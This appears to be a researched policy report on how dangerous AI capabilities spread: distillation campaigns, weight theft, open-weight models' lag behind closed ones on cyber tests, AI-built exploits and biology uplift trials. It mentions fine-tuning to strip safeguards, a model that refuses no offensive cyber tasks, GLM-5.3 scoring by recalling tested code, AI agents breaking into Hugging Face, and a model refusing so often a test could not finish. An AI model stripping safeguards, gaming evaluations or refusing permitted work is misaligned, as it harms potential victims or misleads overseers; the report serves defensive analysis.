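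Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can improve an ability that a model already partly has, but it rarely teaches the model a whole field. Removing safeguards is easier because the model doesn't need any new knowledge. OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss-120b for harmful tasks before release to see how dangerous other people could make it. Algorithmic progress matters mainly because it lets developers release better base models, and the same few hours of fine-tuning then produce a more capable model.

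### Distilling from a stronger model

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student to minimise

−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. These probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which gives only the one token that actually came next. The company Hugging Face produced an early example in 2019. Its DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the GPU time that Facebook had used for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. That figure leaves out the cost of training the teacher, and DistilBERT started from some of BERT's own weights.

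Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they train the student to reproduce written answers instead. The Shanghai researchers did this with about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1, which they translated using a second OpenAI model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The teacher can also score the student's answers, and those scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

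This route takes more skill than fine-tuning on a ready-made dataset. The developer has to choose useful questions, filter the answers and train a student model capable enough to learn from them. NDTV reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If the teacher model refuses to discuss pathogens, the student has no answers about them to copy. General skills such as programming do transfer, however, and can be misused later.

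Better algorithms make a capable student model cheaper to train, so more developers can use a strong teacher model, though they still need someone else to build the teacher.

### The dispute over distillation in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a rubric. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

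Later figures are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) takes them from a report that Anthropic published in September:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million in three months |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure quoted |
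| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million in three months |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |

The periods differ, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

If answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield roughly 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on that text would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2's whole training run took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 500 times as much. Distillation on this scale therefore supplements a large training run rather than replacing it. The answers could still have a large effect, because a worked example of hard reasoning can teach a model far more than an average web page.

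Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request records and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it published a summary instead of the underlying records. It also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, which is plausible, but the announcement includes no tests of such models.

In April, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify, within 180 days, the companies responsible for distillation campaigns and to publish a list of them. The bill would also allow sanctions. A day later, the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes as describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum promised to share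 information with AI companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Defense One (2026) noted that it named no companies. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but acknowledges that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory they issued together in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

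The agencies infer that distillation plays a central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies value American models' answers, but they don't show how good the companies' own models would be without those answers. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, though they could have contributed to later versions.

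China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

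*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Technical defences have moved faster. Anthropic claims that its new safeguards leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reports. If outsiders confirm this, later Chinese models will provide a rough test of the dispute, because developers who depended on copied answers should fall behind.

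### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, without delay, and may get a model that the developer never meant to release. The theft takes an insider or skilled intruders, but running the stolen model then costs the same as running an open one of that size. Weights can also leak quickly after limited sharing. In early 2023, someone publicly posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers.

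The size of the file gives defenders some protection. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second, and about three months at 1 megabit a second, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Algorithmic progress weakens this defence, because a smaller file can hold the same capability.

Methods are much harder to guard because a few pages may be enough to describe a training technique, and an employee who changes jobs may remember it. Anyone who steals a technique still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but the saving can be large, since private techniques mattered about as much as shared ones in Mertens and colleagues' data. Private techniques become more valuable to steal as they improve, which is one reason some researchers propose stricter secrecy.

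### Cheaper training or copying

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough test of how much each contributes. The table compares three open models with earlier closed models of similar ability.

| Open model | Earlier closed model | Time between releases | Open model's compute relative to the closed model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 month | 1.4 times |
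| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 months | about an eighth |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 6 months | about an eleventh |

Cheaper training had little to do with Meta's release, because Meta could afford a larger run than Anthropic's and chose to publish the result. DeepSeek and Moonshot used much less compute than the companies they were following, so efficiency clearly mattered for them. If efficiency improves 10× a year, an eightfold saving in compute should take about 11 months and an elevenfold saving more than a year, but DeepSeek took three months and Moonshot six.

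Distillation could account for some of the difference, since the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher. The closed models may also have used more compute than their ability required, or the open ones may have been better tuned to the benchmarks, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. These comparisons can't establish what share is due to copying, but they do show that measured catch-up progress is partly copying. Copying is unlikely to explain all of it, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find fast progress.

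An earlier article in Just Security says that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although the United States has roughly 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close with far less compute, which is about as strong a claim as the public evidence supports.

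Nearly every user who has a copy of Kimi K2.5 got it because Moonshot published the weights. Cheaper training affects users indirectly, by letting developers with less compute train models worth releasing, so more developers could release a given capability. If two developers can train such a model and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 36%. With ten developers, it is 89%. Once one of them publishes the weights, the price of training no longer limits who can have that capability.

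Releases also help other developers catch up. An analysis cited by Just Security argues that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories reach others through published designs and open weights. A company can then benefit from distillation without sending Claude a prompt.

If developers released no models, the delay would depend much more on training costs. By the earlier calculation, a start-up with $1 million would have to wait between about 1.7 and 3.2 years to afford to train a capability that initially cost $100 million, and most individuals would have to wait longer. Those estimates are therefore a poor guide to when the public will get a capability that some well-funded developer is willing to release.

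### The case for releasing weights

Open weights have large benefits, and most people who download them mean no harm. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company. Users can keep a version that works for them, and competition from free models holds down prices. Releasing weights also prevents a few companies or governments from controlling who may use a powerful technology. American firms have built products on Chinese open models, and Just Security warns that sanctions on the Chinese developers would raise hard questions for those firms.

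Research depends on open models too. Ho, Denain and colleagues could estimate how capability rises with compute because Meta had published several generations of Llama. Outsiders can study an open model's internal workings and test new safeguards on it, which a company that keeps its model closed may not allow.

Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people trying to use Claude for cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and other harms between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic could see and stop this activity, which the developer of an open model cannot do once someone has a private copy.

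The added danger of releasing an open model depends on what people could not already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. For most models so far, the added danger has probably been small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. That could change with a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon, because the developer could not take it back. Open models usually come out several months after closed models of similar ability, so a developer has some evidence from the use of those closed models before deciding whether to release, but none about capabilities that the leading companies have kept internal.

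## How long defenders have, measured in cyber capability

The preparation time starts when a dangerous capability first appears in a model whose developer controls its use, and ends when that capability becomes available without those controls, usually in an open-weight model. During this time, defenders can use the controlled model to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have a model as capable.

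Researchers have measured defenders' preparation time most directly for cyber capability, the skill of finding software flaws and using them to break into computers. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so attackers can't use a flaw that defenders fix first.

### What sets the preparation time

Suppose the first developer trains a model with *C*₁ FLOP and a follower can use only *C*₂. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the follower waits *h* years between finishing its model and releasing it, the preparation time in years is

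*T* = log(*C*₁/*C*₂) / log *r* + *h*

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's current capability if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, one year if it improves 10×, and seven months if it improves 50×. Distillation can shorten this delay, and theft can eliminate it.

The delays researchers have measured for cyber capability are mostly four to seven months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a follower with a quarter to half of the leader's compute would lag by about that long. Only a well-funded company could afford that much compute, so defenders' short preparation time depends on large developers choosing to publish their weights.

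The clearest case of defenders getting a head start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders in its Project Glasswing programme, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable. By their account, defenders had a head start of about four months.

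Z.ai could have given defenders more or less time by changing when it published GLM-5.3. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that the company held the model back for two weeks of extra safety testing. A rival could also have shortened the time defenders had by publishing a comparable model sooner.

Many defenders get less time than the interval suggests. A hospital or a volunteer software project outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview and had to wait for others to find flaws in its software and send fixes.

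Helen Toner of CSET proposed a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", in 2025. She argued that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is the wrong approach to misuse because the cost of reproducing them falls so quickly. Governments should treat a capability's first appearance at the frontier as a warning that it will soon be common, and use the time before then to make society harder to attack. This plan doesn't require permanent control over AI development. Its weakness is that nobody knows in advance how long the buffer will last, since a single developer can end it by releasing a model.

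### Using the stronger model to defend

Pilz and colleagues base their case for defence on the performance effect, which lets the largest spenders look for flaws with better models than most attackers have. Even if models stop improving, the largest spenders can run far more copies than most attackers can. Their advantage is greatest against individuals and smallest against states and large companies, whose models are closer to the frontier. Companies may not build automated defences unless governments pay for them. These defences may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval.

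Whether a better model is enough also depends on how attack and defence respond to investment. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that this response varied widely across several military technologies. Some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. For software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that equal growth in investment on both sides would help attackers at first and defenders later.

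A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has *n* exploitable flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each one in time with probability *d*. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table gives the result for 20 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

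| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When both sides are weak, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. When both are moderately good, the attacker almost always finds one that the defenders missed. Defenders become safe only when they find nearly every flaw. It helps them a great deal to be ahead of the attacker. If they find 99% of the flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker's chance of finding one they missed falls to about 10%.

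That result assumes that defenders can use the stronger model, that users install the fixes, and that the supply of flaws is limited. If each fix reaches only 80% of computers, the attacker's chance of getting into a particular computer rises from about 10% to 89%. If programmers add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, defenders never get close to finding them all. Pilz and colleagues warn that defence may be even harder in biology.

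### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it released its first public estimate of how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

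One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI graded 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

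At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare results over time. The open models still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

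The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

On this range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it can't keep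 a long plan going.

AISI estimates from these results that the delay is four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 gave an estimate of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, the costs were:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
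| One 100-million-token run on a range | about $85 | about $85 | about $46 | $1.19 |
| One narrow task, compared with Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | – | $6.12 | – |
| One narrow task, compared with Opus 4.5 | – | $12.50 | – | $0.28 |

The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On the range, $1,000 would buy about 840 runs of V4-Pro or about 12 of Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help when a model fails by chance, but much less when it always gets stuck at the same step.

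The tests are limited as evidence about real attacks because the simulated networks had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study compares open models only with closed ones released up to February 2026. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. The study's results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them.

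The difference was large on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. In June, GLM-5.2 was still stalling a third of the way through the company network. That month, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

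The delay between closed and open models can also be expressed as a difference in capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if open models trail by four to seven months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The older delay of six to ten months would mean tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than this trend, so defenders with access to them had a larger lead than the delay in months suggests.

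### Why other estimates differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which puts GLM-5.2 four months behind. This matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. CAISI used separate challenges rather than long simulated attacks, so its method would not reveal the weakness AISI found on the ranges. For overall ability, CAISI found that the closest match was GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

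CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. For the closed models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full capability. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The score measures how powerful a model's exploits are, so it gives credit for partial success. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

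CAISI also found signs that public tests overstate the open model's ability. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. But on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6.

The research firm Lyptus measured how far open models lag, with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of about 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so on its measure open models were one doubling behind. These results depend on how many tokens models can use. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

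The estimates for GLM-5.3 are further apart. Reuters reports that the US government put it about four months behind leading American systems. Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber capability.

| Source | Open model | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
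| AISI, main range | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | open models generally | 5.7 months |
| US government, in Reuters | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The sudden advance in April could explain much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. If a test rates it equal to Mythos Preview, the delay is four months, from April to August. If a test rates it slightly lower, the closest match may be a closed model from February, and the delay becomes six months. When the frontier advances in jumps, a small difference in score can change the estimate by months, so Barry's longer delay is poor evidence that the gap widened after AISI's study. All these figures are close to Epoch AI's average delay of four months for general capability.

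In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder test that Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued publicly that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so the government's estimate is useful as a separate check.

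GLM-5.3 did less well on longer simulated attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it thirteen attack scenarios with several stages each, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though Reuters notes that the tests were not identical.

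Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 remembered some of the code it was tested on, a problem that affects many cyber tests. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had recalled the original code, which gave it a clue or confirmed what it had already found. These scores therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may affect the absolute scores more than the measured delay between open and closed models.

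### From a published fix to a working exploit

A fix protects people only after it reaches them, and in open-source software attackers can read it before then. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this interval to attack two web browsers, given only information that was public on the day of each release.

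GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The exploits could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page in one of these versions. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. The team spent about as much on Chrome but did not produce a working exploit.

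For the most recent Firefox versions, the exploits also relied on an unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Mozilla now ships updates every week, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and shorten the time from testing to release. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

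In the calculation with 20 flaws, a fix only ever reduces the attacker's chances. In practice, publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is, so users who install it late can be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. The stronger model's head start therefore helps only if defenders can distribute fixes faster than attackers can learn from them.

### The disclosures of October 2026

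In the second half of October 2026, so many serious flaws and breaches became public that security workers began to call the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by a security company, followed the main incidents to see what came of them:

| Incident | Fix or containment | Exploitation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites ("PHP2Shell") | 21 October | Widespread attempts and some confirmed break-ins |
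| Flaw in Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | Confirmed by the US government, with few details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a media server | early August | Confirmed; attackers installed cryptocurrency miners |
| New flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers | 21 October | None |
| Earlier GitLab flaw | 12 October | Attempts |
| Compromised certificate keys at eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

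PHP2Shell caused the most alarm because around 70% of websites reportedly use PHP. The security firm Calif found the flaws and built exploits in early August, using its own experts and OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found them independently with AI. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays these details from WIRED. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. Sundararajan's *Black October* traces suspicions about them back to 2004.

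About eleven weeks passed between Calif's first exploit and the public fix. This gave defenders a head start, but details leaked before the fix was ready, and Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The Guardian reported that on the day of the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and later "millions". The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

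Far fewer attacks were confirmed to have succeeded than were attempted. WIRED reported on 24 October that the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. Hacktron explains that an exploit written for one PHP server rarely works on another without adjustment. On 26 October, the firm Dream Research reported that attackers had taken control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, has confirmed that attackers exploited the flaws.

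Many users could not install a fix immediately. A day after the announcement, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), PHP 8.1 and older had no official release with the fix, and the Linux distributor Red Hat had not yet repaired one of the PHP versions it supplies. Volunteers did much of the work on the older versions. Plex's developers had issued a fix in early August, but in October attackers were still breaking into servers that had not installed it.

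### How much did open models contribute?

AI clearly helped people discover PHP2Shell, but they used models from OpenAI and Google rather than a downloaded model. Hacktron also tested which models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models did so within hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. Dream Research found signs that the firewall attackers used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote their exploit. Nobody has published evidence that an open-weight model caused any of the incidents in the table.

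Some of the events grouped under "Black October" have little to do with new AI models. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* lists a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper that took place between April and July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It also points out that people are finding more software flaws, but successful attacks have not necessarily risen equally.

Open models may have played a part despite the lack of evidence. A person who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, so investigators would find it hard to identify the model. Dream Research had already reported in August that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can produce working exploits for current software.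 For October itself, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that closed models sped up discovery and that a leak and slow repairs left people exposed.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that fears about open models were exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little had changed more than a month after its release. He thought that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump in danger.

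*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) returned to the claim on 30 October. Lambert still largely stands by it, but nervously, and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects the whole industry to have to make a costly change in how it maintains software, and he gives more credit to those AI safety writers who had predicted instability rather than disaster. He maintains his main argument that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

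Lambert's original test was weak because a month is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice. But the October events don't refute him, since nobody has linked them to open models. Both sides have made predictions that the next year of incident reports could test, if investigators can find out which models attackers used.

### Open models in defenders' hands

Open models also help defenders because, unlike restricted programmes, they are available to anyone without an application. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the argument that followed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry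 Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called that overstated, saying that hospitals cannot change their methods in a week as criminal groups can.

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, which makes it useful to criminals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. A defender studying an attack could meet the same refusals, and would then need an open model or special access to a closed one.

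Hugging Face is an unusual defender, however, because its staff work with AI models every day. The owner of an old website is more likely to depend on automatic updates than to run a language model. Wider access to models helps such owners only indirectly, when software maintainers use the models to find and fix flaws sooner.

Nobody knows how many flaws are left to find. Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that more old flaws would surface but "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, defenders may eventually reach the bottom rows of the table, where both sides find nearly everything and attackers rarely succeed. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, expects things to get much worse first and wrote in October that security teams would have to hold on for about 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, attackers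 will have models as good as October's best for roughly the last year of that period.

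## Biological misuse and harms that need little compute

Advanced hacking skill appeared first in the largest models and reached open ones some months later. Pilz and colleagues expect the ability to design biological weapons to spread in the same way, because designing them probably requires a very capable model. Other dangers have never depended on large models. Specialised programs for biological design can be small, as can models that write scam emails or imitate a voice. Algorithmic progress has less effect on who can build these, because training them already took little compute.

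### Specialised biological models

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known specialised biological model. An early version took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, well under a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. One current data-centre GPU running at full speed could do that much arithmetic in little more than a day. Such models can be small because they learn from one narrow kind of data, such as DNA or protein sequences, instead of text on every subject.

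Predicting a protein's shape is not dangerous in itself, but related models can design new biological material. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that a fairly small model trained on good genetic data could also design toxins.

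President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold was a million times AlphaFold's training compute, so on its own it would have missed specialised biological models. Even the lower threshold would have covered only models trained with more than a thousand times AlphaFold's compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

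Specialised models have mostly been useful to people who already know how to prepare the data and interpret the results. That is changing, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. In 2023 GPT-4 could explain how to use protein design tools, whereas today's AI agents can do some of the design work themselves. A small biological model can become more dangerous even if it stays the same, because a better general model makes it easier to use. GovAI also points out that experts can use agents to test far more designs than before.

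### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether general models help people do biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks modelled on the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

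Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the techniques. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
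| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons. The group with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. The team had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

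In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously, but only weak evidence that they did not help at all. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not test whether they help trained biologists.

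### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Tests on a computer gave very different results for the same generation of models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice questions, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

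The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. So even on a written test, the models' own scores greatly overstated how much they helped novices.

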